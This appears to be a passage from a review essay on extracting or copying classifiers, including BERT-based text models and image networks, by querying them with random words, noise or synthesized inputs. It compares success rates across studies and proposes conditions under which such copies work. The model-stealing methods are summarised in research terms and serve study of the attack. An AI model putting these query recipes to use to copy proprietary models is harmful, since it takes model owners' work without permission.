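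They prove that a learner can still identify some kinds of rule efficiently, such as "the review contains 'awful', or it contains both 'dull' and 'long'". For rules of this general form, the learner also needs a second kind of query, in which it proposes a complete rule and receives an input that the rule gets wrong. The running time may grow with the number and length of the inputs that get bad answers, so the guarantee is weak if most queries get bad answers.

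### The victim as labeller and target

The digit project aimed to train a network to read digits as people do, but people have no definite label for a blurred image. Someone copying a classifier wants to match the victim model's outputs, so whatever label the victim returns for a nonsense string is correct by definition. A fixed model also gives the same answer every time. In the 1997 paper's terms, the victim's answers about its own behaviour contain no omissions or errors.

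Victim models can disagree about nonsense queries, as the five SQuAD victims trained from different seeds did, but a copier queries only one victim and so doesn't encounter this disagreement. Soft labels also help. If a classifier gives a blurry image 52% for "5" and 48% for "7", those probabilities show exactly how close the choice was, whereas a person forced to pick one digit gives only the digit.

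This removes the conflict over labels, but it doesn't explain why the copies work on real text. A copy could match the victim on every nonsense query and still fail on real sentences. Something like this happened in the digit experiment by Kitkana and Arora, where altered training left students no better than chance on real digits, even though they matched the teacher's outputs on noise as closely as before. Experiments with image classifiers show more directly that a machine labeller is not enough.

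### Random noise on image classifiers

Pal and colleagues describe a 2016 attack by Tramèr and others that used uniformly random inputs to copy simple models, namely logistic regression models, decision trees, support vector machines and networks with one hidden layer. This is unsurprising for logistic regression, because the math is the same as for an output layer on a frozen encoder, with the raw input in place of the embedding.

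Pal and colleagues then tried uniform noise on a network with 12 convolutional layers that returned only hard labels. With 100,000 noise images, agreement between copy and victim was 45.5% for German traffic signs, about 20% for handwritten digits, 17.6% for clothing and 10.6% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the same number of ordinary photographs, agreement was between 81.6% and 98.8%. They attribute the low agreement to the labels the victims gave to noise, which were mostly "6" for the digit network and mostly "frog" for the CIFAR-10 network.

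Micaelli and Storkey (2019) report the same pattern in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*. A simple student trained on a teacher's answers to random noise reached 90% on MNIST digits, but several CIFAR-10 networks put most uniform noise in a single class. They suggest that boundaries between classes are sparser away from real images, so a student would learn little about them from queries there.

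If one dominant class is the problem, balancing the answers should solve it. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2021) tested this in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*. Their CIFAR-10 teacher put 99.94% of noise images in one class. They kept drawing noise until the teacher had assigned roughly equal numbers to every class, then trained students on the teacher's soft labels. For comparison, they did the same with real images unrelated to the task. The table gives the students' accuracy on real test images.

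| Teacher's task | Noise as drawn | Noise, answers balanced | Unrelated real images, answers balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 81.6% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 33.5% | 70.2% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.1% | 5.4% | 45.2% |

Balancing improved the score on every task and more than doubled it on clothing, but on the harder tasks balanced noise still scored far below real images. Data augmentation, which adds altered versions of each image, raised the CIFAR-10 scores to 47.5% for unbalanced noise and 67.4% for balanced noise, so noise can score higher than the table shows.

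Balancing the classes would be expensive for someone who pays per query. A balanced CIFAR-10 set needs about 5,000 images per class, but some classes received 0.03% of the noise or less. At 0.03%, collecting 5,000 images for one class takes about 17 million queries.

### The kind of noise

Krishna and colleagues say that earlier work succeeded on shallow models and failed on deeper ones, with one recent exception. In that exception, *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019), Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer copied a network with two convolutional layers by sending it 600,000 images of black and white pixels chosen independently at random. The proportion of white pixels varied from 1% to 91% across the set. They knew the network's architecture and received soft labels.

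| Victim's task | Victim | Copy | Queries whose top answer was the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| notMNIST (letters) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

Varied predictions from the original classifier aren't enough to produce a good copy. The letter classifier spread its predictions most evenly across the classes, yet its copy was no better than guessing and put most letters in one class. The clothing classifier almost never predicted "sneaker", yet its copy reached 75.3% accuracy, although the copy classified many sneakers and ankle boots as sandals. Roberts and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare classes during training, which may have limited the harm from uneven predictions.

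They also compared kinds of noise on MNIST, using 60,000 images and a shorter training run. Uniform grey noise gave 11.7% and independent black and white pixels gave 76.6%. Noise from the Ising model, a physics model that can produce images whose neighbouring pixels tend to match, gave the best result, 98.0%. In the main experiment, independent pixels had given a lower figure even with ten times as many images. They attribute the Ising model's result to real images also having correlated neighbouring pixels.

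Uniform noise failed on this shallow network too, so depth is not the whole explanation. But uniform noise can work on digits, since it produced the 81.6% for MNIST in the earlier table on LeNet-5, another small network. The studies differ in too many details to say which difference matters most.

Images with little meaning to people can also teach a student a great deal. The main method in Micaelli and Storkey trains a second network to generate images on which student and teacher differ, then trains the student on the teacher's outputs. Most of these images look like fine patterns, yet the student reached 83.7% on CIFAR-10 without training on real photographs. This method needs the teacher's internal gradients, which a query interface doesn't provide. Some other optimized noise has been useless. Students trained on the noise in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) scored about 13.5% on CIFAR-10,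 which the paper attributes to a drastic change in the input distribution.

### Four conditions

Together, the text and image experiments suggest four conditions for training a useful classifier on artificial queries, though none of the papers proposes or tests all four as a set.

1. The labeller gives a real answer to enough of the queries.
2. Its answers vary from query to query.
3. The answers depend on features that also matter for real inputs.
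4. The learner can carry what it learns from those answers over to real inputs.

The human labellers' answers varied, but two people could disagree about the same blur, so the answers depended partly on the person and not just on the strokes in the image. This broke the link between the answers and useful features. The learner was also unusually sensitive to inconsistent answers because bisection relies on every answer, whereas training by small steps on thousands of labels can average out much of the inconsistency. A modern network might have learned something from the same answers, and the 1997 account doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the labellers.

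The SQuAD victim that could reply "unanswerable" declined nearly all random-word queries, and the surrogate learned to do little but decline. The theory of "I don't know" answers does not help here, because it assumes that such answers are limited in number. The victim also declined most WIKI queries, but the surrogate trained on them was far better, so a minority of real answers can be enough to train a surrogate if those answers are good.

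A deep CIFAR-10 network's answers to uniform noise hardly vary. Balancing them recovers part of the loss, and the remaining gap to real images must come from the features or the learner. The letter classifier is similar, since its answers varied and the copy still failed. Neither experiment can separate the two causes, because that requires training a different learner on the same answers.

In the QANet experiment, QANet and BERT-large were both trained on the same victim's answers to the same kinds of random-word queries, but only BERT-large became a good surrogate. The answers therefore contained enough information about the task, but QANet couldn't generalize from them to real questions.

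Keskar and colleagues don't report how much the victim's answers varied, so the conditions can't be used to judge the COVID-19 vocabulary. The failure of random words on BoolQ remains unexplained for the same reason.

The condition about features also risks being circular, because the easiest evidence that the answers depended on useful features is that the copy worked. Avoiding this would require first measuring that dependence independently of the copy's success. One possible measure is agreement between victims with different seeds, since Krishna and colleagues found that copies were better when trained on queries on which five victims agreed.

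### How unnatural random words are

Random-word queries have realistic words and lengths, and realistic overlap between premise and hypothesis or between question and paragraph. One could therefore object that they are rearranged natural text rather than noise, and that the fair comparison with images is Ising noise, not uniform noise.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, strings of random letters trained far worse MNLI surrogates than random words did. Pal and colleagues tried uniformly random words on text classifiers that predate BERT, small convolutional networks on pretrained word vectors. With 100,000 queries and hard labels, the surrogates agreed with the classifiers on more than 70% of single sentences from film reviews. Agreement was only 53.2% for whole film reviews (guessing gives about half), 35.5% for news topics and 21.6% for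 sorting questions into six types. Real words therefore don't guarantee success, and the recipe and the pretrained encoder both contribute.

The objection narrows the 2019 result to nonsense made from realistic parts. But it doesn't explain the difference from 1992, because the blurs were also made from realistic parts. The algorithm blended real handwritten digits, and people still couldn't label the results consistently.

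### Queries that start from real examples

Learning theorists also had doubts about synthesized queries. Freund, Seung and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the general relevance of the successes was unclear because each applied to one class of targets. They cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that synthesized queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC learning, which requires the learner to reach a low error, with high probability, on inputs from the same source as its examples. The label of a synthesized input gives the learner information about the target, but not about which inputs occur in practice. Someone copying a BERT classifier gets information about likely inputs from an encoder pretrained on billions of words and from query recipes that imitate the task.

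A learner can also get some of it by starting each query from a real example. Baum and Lang showed how this helps when they trained a network to tell whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The target had 200 parallel hyperplanes, one for each step in the count. Searches between 30,000 pairs of random strings found only 46 of them, yet the network was 99.7% accurate. Random strings nearly always contain close to 100 ones, so searches that started from them found the hyperplanes needed to classify such strings. *Interactive query learning for isolated speech recognition* (Hwang and Li, 1992) likewise started each synthesized query from a real training sequence.

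The digit experiment failed even when it started from a real example, because the search then moved toward the decision boundary. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (2021) does the opposite to copy image classifiers. It starts with random noise and moves each image away from the boundary, on the grounds that real training images usually lie further from it than noise does.

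Two sentences have no midpoint, and Baum and Lang note that their method cannot handle binary inputs for the same reason. An edit to a sentence swaps one real word for another, so every word is still in the encoder's vocabulary. The WIKI recipes make such edits without looking for a boundary, so a person would still find some of the edited sentences easy to label. In the 2019 experiments, these queries trained better surrogates than random words did.
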